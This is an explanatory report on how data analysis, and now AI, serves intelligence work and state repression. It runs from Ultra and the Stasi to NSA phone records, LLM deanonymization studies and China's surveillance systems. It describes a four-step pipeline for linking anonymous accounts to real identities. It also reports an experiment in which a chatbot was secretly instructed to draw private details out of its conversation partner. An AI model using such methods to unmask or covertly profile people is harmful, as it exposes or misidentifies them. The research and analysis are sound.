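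Speed mattered because most Enigma messages concerned what would happen that day or the next. In May 1942, Bletchley was reading the German army's messages in North Africa at least a week late, and General Erwin Rommel won a major battle at Gazala. From June, the delay averaged 24 hours. The British commander, Claude Auchinleck, believed that Rommel would otherwise have reached Cairo.

The British also had to hide what they knew, because Germany could have secured its ciphers if it had realised they were unsafe. Before attacking a supply ship in the Mediterranean, the British sent an aircraft or submarine to "discover" it and report the sighting by radio, so that the enemy would overhear. According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25.

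Even perfect information was of limited use without enough ships, aircraft and soldiers. Ultra gave the defenders of Crete full details of the German attack plan in May 1941, and they still lost the island, though they inflicted very heavy losses on the Germans. In March 1943, Bletchley was reading the German submarines' messages, but there were now so many submarines that convoys couldn't avoid them. Allied losses nearly reached a level that would have disrupted Britain's supplies. Losses fell once the Allies had more escort ships, better radar and aircraft that could cover the middle of the Atlantic.

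The lead was also fragile. A new version of Enigma kept Bletchley from reading the Atlantic submarines' messages from February to December 1942. For part of that year, the Germans were reading the encrypted messages of the American military attaché in Cairo, from which they learned a good deal about British forces. Data on an enemy's plans is out of date within days, so an archive of old messages couldn't have made up for the loss of new ones.

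### How much did Ultra shorten the war?

In the 1993 lecture, Hinsley estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He reasoned that without it Rommel would have captured Egypt, and clearing North Africa would have taken at least another year. If the Allies had instead invaded France directly, they would have faced many more submarines in the Atlantic. Either way, he thought, they couldn't have landed in Normandy before 1946. The actual campaign from Normandy to Germany's surrender took 11 months, and a later one would have met stronger defences, so the war would have gone on until at least 1947.

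The British Academy's memoir *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918–1998* reports that he at another time gave a lower estimate of one to two years.

The higher figures hold only if nothing else would have ended the war first. The United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. When an audience member asked about it, Hinsley agreed that the Allies might well have used it on Germany. In that case, Ultra may have saved months rather than years. The Soviet army might also have reached Berlin without a landing in France. Hinsley thought historians couldn't settle such questions, and he stuck closely to decisions that Ultra is known to have affected. His account of individual battles is therefore more reliable than his total. He was also judging the importance of his own wartime work.

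Hinsley rejected the bigger claim that Ultra won the war. By the end of 1941, Britain had survived, the Soviet Union had withstood the first German offensives and the United States had entered the war. Ultra had contributed little to any of this. Shortening a world war by even a year is an enormous achievement for an organisation that grew to about 7,000 people. But Ultra helped stronger armies win sooner, and it probably wouldn't have saved them if they had been weaker.

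### Too much information, or too little?

A state can read an enemy's messages without understanding what they mean. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii, in December 1941, American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. That September, Tokyo had told its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships were in each. In hindsight this looks like preparation for an air raid, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in many other ports at the time.

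The American historian Roberta Wohlstetter used the attack on Pearl Harbor to explain the difference between signals and noise in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). A signal is a clue to what is going to happen, while noise is material that points somewhere else or nowhere. American officers also had good reasons to expect an attack on the Soviet Union, the Philippines or British Malaya. Wohlstetter concluded that they had enough relevant material but failed to see Pearl Harbor coming because they had too much that was irrelevant.

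Secrecy made the signals harder to find. The Americans protected their codebreaking by showing the decoded messages to only a few people, who had to return them after reading. So hardly anyone could compare one month's messages with the next, and the commanders in Hawaii saw very few of them. Ultra's users also had strict rules, but Bletchley passed its results to commanders who could act on them.

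David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, later disagreed with Wohlstetter. He argued that the United States had too little good information, because Japan hadn't told its diplomats about the raid, so their messages couldn't reveal it. The disagreement matters for AI because a machine that could read everything at once would help a great deal in separating signals from noise, but it couldn't find a plan that none of the messages mentioned.

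### The Stasi's files

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, collected more about its own population than almost any other organisation of its time. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people in the country. Historians' estimates of how many informants it had range from about 110,000 to 190,000. Its surviving files fill roughly 111 kilometres of shelves.

The Stasi knew its organised opponents well. In June 1989 it counted about 160 opposition groups across East Germany, with some 2,500 active members. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig alone. The authorities had thousands of police and soldiers ready but decided not to use force. The Berlin Wall opened a month later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

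More files would hardly have helped the East German government in 1989. Stasi officers had reported on shortages and on how many people wanted to leave. But they couldn't repair the economy, make the Soviet Union send in tanks as it had in 1953, or close Hungary's border with Austria, through which thousands of East Germans were escaping.

The Stasi's files may have helped the regime before 1989. It lasted for 40 years, and the Stasi may have stopped many small groups from becoming large ones. Fear of Soviet tanks probably also deterred opposition, and it's hard to separate the two effects. But once tens of thousands of people were in the streets, knowing the leaders' names couldn't stop the protests without a willingness to shoot.

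### The US Army's files on protesters

During the Vietnam War, the American military scattered electronic sensors along supply routes in Laos. The US Army also gathered data at home because it wanted warning of riots that its troops might have to put down. Former agents told a Senate hearing that 1,500 plainclothes soldiers had watched peace marches, party conventions, a union meeting and a church youth group, according to UPI's *Ex-agents describe spying on civilians* (1971).

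Staff of the Senate's Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights then examined many of the files. In *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972), they estimated that the Army had reasonably current files on the political activities of at least 100,000 people with no connection to the armed forces. Some entries described people's finances, sex lives or psychiatric histories. A computer in the Pentagon's basement printed lists of coming protests, including peaceful ones.

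The Army's files were disorganized, and different units had built their own collections without checking anyone else's. When the Senate staff took the names of 100 well-known Americans from one Army computer and looked for them in another, they found only 22. They wrote that their main impression after long study was of the files' "utter uselessness". A mass of trivial and often incorrect detail gave officials "the illusion of knowledge" and made it harder for them to make sensible decisions.

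The subcommittee was not neutral. Its chairman, Senator Sam Ervin, was a leading critic of the programme, and one of its consultants, Christopher Pyle, was a former Army captain who had testified against it. But even the Army's chief lawyer had called the files the most worthless things he had ever seen and wanted them burned. The files were worthless for predicting riots, but Ervin thought they still endangered the people in them, since an official could use a false entry against someone as easily as a true one.

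According to The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us*, members of Congress from both parties demanded an investigation after a press article revealed the programme. Civilian officials then ordered the Army to destroy many of the files, and the systematic monitoring seems to have stopped.

### Phone records and terrorism

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, collected records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. From 2006, the government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act as its legal authority for the collection.

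An analyst could search the records only with a number that an NSA official had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The search returned everyone who had been in contact with that number, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If each person had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would cover about a million people.

The programme had advantages over asking phone companies for records one number at a time. Searches were almost instant, went back five years, and could reveal links that an investigator would probably miss. Suppose suspect A often calls B, who seems ordinary. A busy investigator might never ask for B's records, which would show that B also calls C, another suspect.

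Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, reviewed it in *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board saw classified documents, watched a demonstration at the NSA and questioned intelligence officials. It also studied the 12 cases in which the intelligence agencies said the phone records had contributed to a success.

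| What the phone records did | Number of the 12 cases |
|---|---|
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
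| Contributed directly to stopping an attack | 0 |

(Some cases count more than once.)

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk phone records changed the outcome of an investigation. The one suspect the records helped identify, Basaaly Moalin, had sent money to al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group, but wasn't planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before and might have found him anyway.

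This is strong evidence, because the agencies had every reason to present their best cases. Some officials replied that the programme was like fire insurance, worth having even if there has never been a fire. The board answered that there had been attempted attacks, on an airliner on Christmas Day and in Times Square, and that the programme gave no warning of them. Two of the board's five members still disagreed with its recommendation to end the programme. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* recounts that Congress first reformed bulk collection of phone records and later shut it down. However, agencies now buy other kinds of personal data from brokers.

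The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was much more positive about a second programme. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA collects the calls and emails of particular foreigners abroad whom it expects to discuss something of intelligence value. The board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) counted about 30 cases in which this collection first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots, and about 20 in which it helped an existing investigation. These cases led to well over 100 arrests.

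The NSA used both Section 702 surveillance and bulk phone records to investigate a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. Under Section 702, it was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when somebody wrote to ask about mixing explosives. The FBI traced the sender, Najibullah Zazi, to Colorado and followed him to New York. The phone records produced one unknown number, which belonged to an accomplice whom the FBI already suspected.

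The two programmes differed in more than targeting, because Section 702 gave analysts the content of messages and the phone programme didn't. Targeted collection can also be large; the NSA targeted 89,138 people in 2013. The board relied on the agencies for its examples, which weakens a favourable finding more than an unfavourable one. In some of these cases the government could have used an ordinary surveillance order, although getting one might have taken weeks.

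### Looking for very rare people

Part of the reason for targeting is that even a very accurate test for rare threats flags mostly innocent people. Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 3,000 terrorist plotters, and the government has a test that correctly flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else. No real test is likely to be nearly this good, yet it would flag about 300,000 innocent people along with 2,970 plotters, so only about 1% of the people flagged would be plotters.

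This happens because the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is in the population searched, is so low. If $p$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of plotters that the test catches and $f$ the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are plotters is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

For half of the flagged people to be plotters, $f$ would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a hundredth of its value in the example.

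The government can instead search a group in which plotters are more common. Suppose 10,000 people have some link to known terrorists, and 100 of them are plotters. The same test flags 99 plotters and about ten innocent people, so 91% of the people it flags are plotters. This resembles Section 702, where the NSA starts with a particular person it has a reason to monitor. Ultra had an even bigger advantage, because practically every Enigma message came from the enemy.

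The list of 303,000 people is still useful because it cuts the number of people to investigate by 99.9% and misses only 30 of the plotters. If checking one person takes ten hours, checking all of them takes about 3 million hours, or a year's work for around 1,700 people. A large country could afford that, and AI might do much of the checking for far less money.

But a second test helps only if it uses different evidence. If it were just as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 91% of the people flagged by both would be plotters. If both tests rely on the same phone records, they may well make the same mistakes. For example, a taxi firm owner who often phones a suspect for work will look suspicious however many times a computer examines the calls.

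A government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people can tolerate far more false alarms. So the same data may be more useful for intimidating a population than for catching terrorists.

### What more analysts could have fixed

Having too few people to read the data did limit what governments could do. The Stasi could never have compared all the files on its 111 kilometres of shelves, and the Army's clerks didn't even match their own lists. The American officers Wohlstetter studied might have done better if someone had sorted every message and tracked several possible attacks at once. AI can take over much of this work.

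In the phone programme, computers had already automated the slow job of tracing calls through several layers of contacts, but the board found little evidence that the extra speed, history and reach had produced results that investigators couldn't have got otherwise. That is a reason not to expect too much from automated analysis. However, the software only matched numbers and couldn't read a conversation or judge whether a call made sense, so an AI system with access to more kinds of records might do better.

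Other limits came from the data. Until the end of 1943, Ultra revealed little about German forces in France because they were using telephone lines instead of radio. Allied planners had to rely on aerial photographs, agents and the French resistance. A faster codebreaking machine would not have helped, because Bletchley could not intercept the messages. An AI system trained on the Army's files would also have learned the mistakes in them.

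Some of the worst failures were political or organisational. In early 2000, the NSA was listening to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future 11 September hijacker, calling from San Diego. Officials later argued that bulk phone records would have revealed where he was. The board replied that the NSA already had the Yemeni number and the government could have asked American phone companies who was calling it.

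The CIA knew that al-Mihdhar had an American visa, but it didn't tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. He was living in San Diego with a long-time FBI informant. A computer could have connected these facts in seconds, but only if both agencies had given it access to their files.

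## What can AI learn from personal data that human analysts could not?

The clues about al-Mihdhar included a name and a telephone number, and software could match those long before language models existed. Such software finds records that share an identifier, such as a name, phone number or number plate, and joins them. Analysts can use the joined records to work out a person's routines and contacts from their movements and communications, which is called pattern-of-life analysis. According to Just Security, the US immigration agency ICE has used FALCON-SA, a tool from the data-analysis company Palantir, to link government and commercial databases and find unknown connections between people.

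This method fails when two records have no identifier in common. Suppose someone on an anonymous forum complains about night shifts at a hospital beside a canal, and mentions a knee operation and a daughter who has just started school. No name or number connects the post to the hospital's staff list. A language model can pick out these facts, infer others, such as the writer's rough age, and look for a nurse who fits all of them. It can also compare the post with writing from other accounts.

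An analyst with a language model can even start without a suspect. Just Security gives the examples of asking who is likely to join a protest against ICE and who might organise an anti-abortion rally. Older software couldn't answer these questions unless somebody had already recorded each person's politics in a form it could search.

In a few hours, a good detective could learn most of what AI can learn from one person's data. AI makes it possible to do this for millions of people, though it does some parts much better than others.

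### Inferring traits from ordinary writing

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran an early test of how much a language model can infer about a writer. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models for facts such as each user's age, income and place of birth. In one example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. OpenAI's GPT-4 linked the phrase to Melbourne, a city particularly associated with this traffic manoeuvre.

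GPT-4 was the most accurate model, and 85.5% of its first guesses about personal attributes were correct. It was right 98% of the time for sex, 86% for location and 78% for age, but only 63% for income. After a commercial anonymisation tool removed every place name, date and organisation it could find, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly about 55% of the time, because local slang and habits remained in the text.

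However, the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, because the researchers inferred the answers from the Reddit users' comments instead of asking the users. They also picked forums where people tend to reveal personal details. The result is better evidence about speed and cost, since GPT-4 was about 240 times faster than the human readers and 100 times cheaper.

A company that runs a chatbot could also steer people into revealing more. Staab and colleagues simulated this with two copies of GPT-4. They secretly instructed one to find out its partner's age, sex and home town, and told the partner not to reveal them. Over 224 conversations, the first copy guessed 59% of these facts correctly.

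### Putting names to anonymous records

Re-identification means linking records stripped of names back to the people they describe. It was possible before language models if the records were neat enough. In the best-known case, Netflix released film ratings without names, and two researchers matched some of them to public reviews on another site.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a version of this attack. They gave language models and an older, purpose-built method a few slightly altered ratings from one of 1,000 Netflix users, and tested whether each could identify that user. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the older method both succeeded about 99% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 identified 79% of users, the older method 56–60%, and Claude 4.5 53%. So when the data is already in a table, a language model's main advantage is that nobody has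 to design a special method for it.

The advantage is far bigger with ordinary text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. There were about 89,000 accounts to choose from. Their software worked in four steps:

1. A language model summarised what each account's posts revealed about its owner.
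2. Another model turned the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the software found the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A language model picked the best of the 100, or none.
4. A stronger model checked that choice and gave a confidence score.

When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the matches were correct, the software found 45% of the accounts. Without the last two steps it found 4.4%, and an adaptation of the old Netflix method found 0.1%.

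Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and let it search the web, with no list of candidates. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave up on most of the rest. Each attempt cost $1–4.

These people were easier to find than most. They had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, which is how the researchers knew the right answers, and someone trying to stay hidden would probably have revealed less. The LinkedIn test also guaranteed that every profile had a matching account. But from a separate test on Reddit users, the researchers estimate that a simpler version of their software would find about 9% of the true matches, with 90% of its guesses correct, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match.

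Having more text from each person makes it much easier to match their accounts. When researchers linked users across different Reddit communities by their comments about films, they matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A company with years of someone's messages therefore has an advantage over a stranger who has seen a few posts.

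How often AI can identify interview subjects depends greatly on who they are. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) traced six of the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work to particular publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. But when Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched for matches to all 1,250 interviews, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%.

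Wen and Li then generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, and the best models named 47–48% of those people. Much of the difference from the 3.4% in the real interviews is probably due to how much the subjects had published about themselves. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the search through the real interviews used a smaller model and had no answer key, so it may have missed people.

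Old records can also become more revealing as AI improves. Ko and colleagues chose 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006, all with repeated clues such as places, jobs and unusual hobbies. An AI agent linked ten of the 40 to named people, and the researchers confirmed the matches from public sources. An old search about an illness or a divorce can still embarrass the person who made it, even though a 2006 search for running shoes is little use to a shop today.

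### Four points on a map

Location records can single people out without a language model. Thousands of phones may be near a railway station at 8:40 on Monday, but far fewer are also near a certain gym on Tuesday night and a certain school on Wednesday afternoon. Lermen and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, which found that four such points, each an approximate place and time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

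The share of people who can be singled out varies between datasets. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone records from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, and that adding more points raised this only to about 80%. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, from de Montjoye's group, models whole populations and concludes that being in a larger population gives people little protection.

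Location records can single out a phone without naming its owner. To link the phone to a person, someone still has to know where that person was on a few occasions, perhaps from dated photographs or card payments. AI could help by collecting those times and places from the person's posts. Whoever holds the location records could then look up everywhere else the phone had been.

### The cost of reading about everybody

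Suppose a government has 100,000 tokens of text on each of 300 million people. That is about 75,000 words per person, the length of a novel, and 30 trillion tokens in total. An AI model could read it all once for $3 million at $0.10 per million tokens, or $30 million at $1 per million.

A human analyst who reads 250 words a minute would need five hours per person, or 1.5 billion hours in total. That is a year's work for about 850,000 analysts. The table is based on an assumed wage of $50 an hour and on Lermen and colleagues' costs for the web searches.

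| Way of examining 300 million people | Cost per person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI reads the text at $0.10 per million tokens | $0.01 | $3 million |
| AI reads the text at $1 per million tokens | $0.10 | $30 million |
| An AI agent investigates each person on the web | $1–4 | $300 million to $1.2 billion |
| Human analysts read the text | $250 | $75 billion |

Relative to population, 850,000 analysts would be about half the Stasi's staff. A state as determined as East Germany could therefore have read this much by hand, but only by using about half of its secret police. Even then, no analyst could have compared one file with more than a tiny fraction of the others.

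The AI figures exclude the cost of collecting the records, writing reports and rereading everything when new records arrive. Even if these made the total ten times higher, most governments and many companies could afford it. Because AI can read the records so cheaply, the scarce resource is now the data rather than the analysts. Many organisations can rent a good language model, but few have a novel's worth of text on everyone in a country.

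### Wrong names and false facts

AI also makes mistakes faster than people can check them. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and asked it to find as much as it could about each. The agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, collected about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, and 93% were correct. Human experts found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes and made no mistakes. The agent found roughly six times as many true facts as the experts, but also about seven false ones per person. Scientists publish a lot about themselves, so the agent might do worse with other people.

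Naming the wrong person can do more harm than getting several facts wrong. If a government put names to a million anonymous accounts and 90% of the names were correct, it would blame 100,000 people for someone else's posts.

A user can reduce this problem by ignoring answers that the model isn't sure about. In Wen and Li's experiment, only 18–45% of the names that the six strongest set-ups suggested were correct, but 89–97% of the names given with high confidence were. However, the same confidence label isn't always equally reliable. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash could search the web, 99% of its "very high" confidence answers were correct, compared with only 55% when it couldn't. Just Security also cites a study in which five language models overestimated their chances of being right by 20–60%.

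False records also make models less accurate. When Wen and Li replaced true details in 143 interviews with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%. Several models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept their original guess. This was sometimes correct, because the researchers had planted the errors. With real records, however, a model that does this could ignore the one detail that proves it has the wrong person.

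Missing records are harder to notice. A person who rarely posts online and pays in cash may seem to have no friends or opinions only because nobody recorded them.

Human review helps only if the reviewers are willing to disagree with the machine. Just Security warns of automation bias, the tendency to assume that a computer's answer is correct. An analyst may also expect more blame for ignoring a real threat than for putting an innocent person on a watchlist. Checking 96 facts by hand could easily take longer than the 18 minutes the experts spent finding 15, so busy analysts will be tempted to skip it.

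### Predicting what people will do

Knowing a lot about someone doesn't necessarily make their future predictable. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, using data on 4,242 American families who had children around 2000. By the time the children were nine, researchers had collected 12,942 pieces of information about each family by interviewing the parents, children and teachers, testing the children and visiting their homes.

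In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used this data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the others. Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average among the families whose outcomes the teams could see. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and somebody who predicts the average for everyone scores 0.

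The best score was about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with just four facts about each family did almost as well. The teams used different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The predictions were also poor for the unusual cases that a social worker would most want to find, such as the families who were evicted.

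This is strong evidence that clever methods couldn't get much more out of these records, but weaker evidence about what a government or a big platform could predict. The teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from, which is very few when there are nearly 13,000 facts about each. The interviews were also years apart, whereas a phone company sees what its customers do every day.

Life2vec, a model that Germans Savcisens and colleagues published in 2023, was trained on far more people. They used the health and work records of millions of Danes, treating each life as a sequence of events much as a language model treats a sentence. In a test group in which about half had died, the model was right about 78% of the time when predicting whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Such deaths are much rarer in the whole population. If 2% of people died and the model were equally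 accurate for those who died and those who survived, only about 7% of the people it flagged would die. Death also depends heavily on illnesses that appear in health records, whereas an eviction may follow a quarrel or job loss that nobody recorded.

Daily movements are much easier to predict. In three months of phone records from 45,000 people, guessing that a person was at their usual place for that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time, and about 90% at night. The order in which people visit places makes them more predictable still. Once this order is taken into account, a typical person's location in the next hour has an uncertainty, $S$, of 0.8 bits, which is like choosing between $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, equally likely places. The highest possible success rate, $P$, then comes from

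$$S = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P) + (1-P)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $N$ is the number of places the person visits. If $N$ is 64, $P$ is about 93%.

That 93% is an upper limit, and forecasters may not reach it. A "place" here is the area around a phone mast, about three square kilometres on average, so a correct guess may not reveal which building someone is in.

Most of this success comes from people's routines. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* used more precise records from over 400 people and found that new places, and places people visit only once, are a major limit on prediction accuracy. A phone's location history is therefore very good for predicting where its owner will sleep tonight, but much worse for predicting when they will first go to a protest.

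## Does data on a population help a government suppress opposition?

A government can stop a protest by detaining the few people who would have organised it, or by making everyone else too frightened to turn up. Neither method requires very accurate forecasts, and the government doesn't have to predict who would have joined.

### How records help with repression

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, explains why finding organisers is valuable to a dictator. Suppose a town has 10,000 unhappy people. 100 are committed opponents, and the rest would protest only if somebody organised it. People hide their opinions, so the government can't tell who the 100 are. It therefore spends money on everybody, through services such as clinics and pensions, to give the other 9,900 less reason to join in. Once surveillance reveals the 100, arresting them costs less than this spending. Xu predicts that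 better surveillance will lead to more arrests and less welfare spending.

A government can also punish people without arresting them. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. It put the list into an easy-to-use program called Maisanta and sent the program to government offices. Xu cites research finding that the earnings of people on the list then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The government needed only a reliable list of names to do this, not AI. A government could use the same list to reward everyone who wasn't on it.

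Surveillance may also deter people the police have never noticed, as long as it seems powerful to them. According to *Global AI Ethics* (2019), the Chinese government routinely exaggerates what its systems can do. In one popular story, a face-recognition system picked out a wanted man among 60,000 people at a pop concert. But the police's "smart glasses" worked only if a person stood still for several seconds, and the billboards that displayed jaywalkers' faces relied on staff sorting through photographs by hand.

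Automated surveillance could reduce the number of people a government needs to suppress opposition. The Stasi relied on a huge staff, any of whom could have leaked a file or refused an order. *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021), a report from the United States Institute of Peace, warns that digital surveillance gives protesters fewer chances to win over people who work for the regime. For example, if the police arrest organisers at home before a protest, soldiers may never face a crowd they might refuse to shoot.

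### Face recognition and protest in China

Police departments across China bought face-recognition software at different times and in different amounts. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares these purchases with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It covers 344 prefectures, which are cities and their surrounding areas. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face-recognition software in the next quarter.

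It is hard to tell whether the software works, because police may buy it where they expect trouble, so the places with the most software may also have the most protests. The economists used the weather to get around this problem. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether unrest would break out in a particular prefecture. The police can't choose the weather, so the economists could test whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more software than in places that had bought less.

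An extra standard deviation of police face recognition reduced the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. The reduction was more than half when police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone had no clear effect. This fits the idea that footage gives a government little power without software to search it.

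Unlike the weather, police purchases of face recognition weren't random. A force that buys it may also recruit informants or put more pressure on local journalists, and either could reduce the unrest reported in the news. Beraja and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result doesn't just reflect well-run places buying modern technology. Accounting for police hiring also hardly changed the result.

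Police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought the software, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This gives some support to the idea that surveillance saves labour. But the study can't show whether the software reduced unrest by identifying protesters or by scaring them. It also mostly covers small local incidents in a stable country, and the economists don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. A drop of a quarter in weather-related protests is weak evidence of what would happen if 70,000 people marched, as they did in Leipzig.

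### More arrests and less welfare

Xu tested the prediction about arrests and welfare on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that China began planning in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. The system was particularly useful against petitioners, people who travel to a provincial capital or Beijing to complain about local officials. When a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket, it alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

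By 2005, about 40 prefectures had finished the first phase and about 280 had not. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups. Police, prosecutors and courts in the early group spent 3.6–11.6% more than they otherwise would have, depending on the method. In an average county in the early group, that spending grew by about 29 million yuan more than in the late group, while welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less and agricultural spending by 10 million less. Education spending didn't clearly change.

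This comparison is weaker than the one based on weather. The data end in 2007, only two years after the early group finished. Xu identified that group from Ministry of Public Security awards for excellent work, and an ambitious police chief who wins awards may also be good at winning bigger budgets. Some of the money also went to fighting ordinary crime.

The second phase gives better evidence because the government introduced street cameras to 660 pilot counties across the country in three waves, and past political arrests didn't predict which counties it chose. Xu counted political prisoners using a list that a US government commission compiles from human rights groups' records. After the cameras started working, a pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than would otherwise be expected. The average was 0.13, so the rate nearly doubled.

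In absolute terms, this is about 63 more known detentions a year across all 660 counties. The list surely misses many people, and reporting may have improved in the pilot counties, though it would have had to improve just as the cameras arrived. Still, if 63 is anywhere near right, the cameras helped the police pick out a few individuals, as Xu's theory predicts. It didn't lead to mass arrests. (The effect on public services was mixed. Pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but no fewer welfare centres or pupils.)

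Xu measures repression, and Beraja and colleagues measure protest. The studies complement each other, but neither measures both, so neither traces whether surveillance cameras lead to arrests that then prevent protests.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

In Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live, the authorities used data to detain people on a far larger scale. Their main system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combined records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that connected police officers to the platform for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app flagged people for investigation if they used an unusual amount of electricity, carried a phone registered to someone else or often avoided using their front door.

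Many of these rules were simple. For example, the platform could flag someone for driving a car registered to another person. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. The authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to "education and training" camps and placed about 700 in criminal detention.

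Such rules would be almost useless for finding terrorists, but they worked for controlling a population because the authorities were willing to detain people on very weak evidence. The platform gave them a reason to pick particular people and a list for officers to work through.

These investigations are good evidence of how the platform worked, but they can't show how much difference it made. There was no similar region without the platform to compare Xinjiang with, and the authorities might have detained just as many people without it, using informants and quotas. Beraja and colleagues' study doesn't help much, because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang.

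Xinjiang is also a poor example of surveillance saving labour, because officers had to staff checkpoints, visit homes, enter data and run the camps. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe a similar combination of digital technology and grassroots organisations across China.

### When people hide what they think

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI may mislead dictators. Frightened people don't say what they think, and frightened officials don't report bad news. An AI system that learns from their words will give the ruler the impression that everything is fine. The ruler then makes worse decisions, and the system can't correct them because nobody dares to supply the missing information.

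This is a serious problem for surveillance that depends on what people say. Suppose a factory worker hates the government but praises it online. A model that reads the worker's posts will probably classify the worker as loyal. Phone locations, ID scans and payments don't depend on anyone's honesty, so the worker's phone may still show that they spent Sunday evening at the home of a banned union's leader.

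People can hide their movements too, but they have to give up more to do it. They can leave their phones at home, pay in cash and stop seeing certain friends. In Xinjiang, precautions like these could attract police attention. And if people avoid surveillance by no longer meeting, the government gets worse data but has still prevented them from organising.

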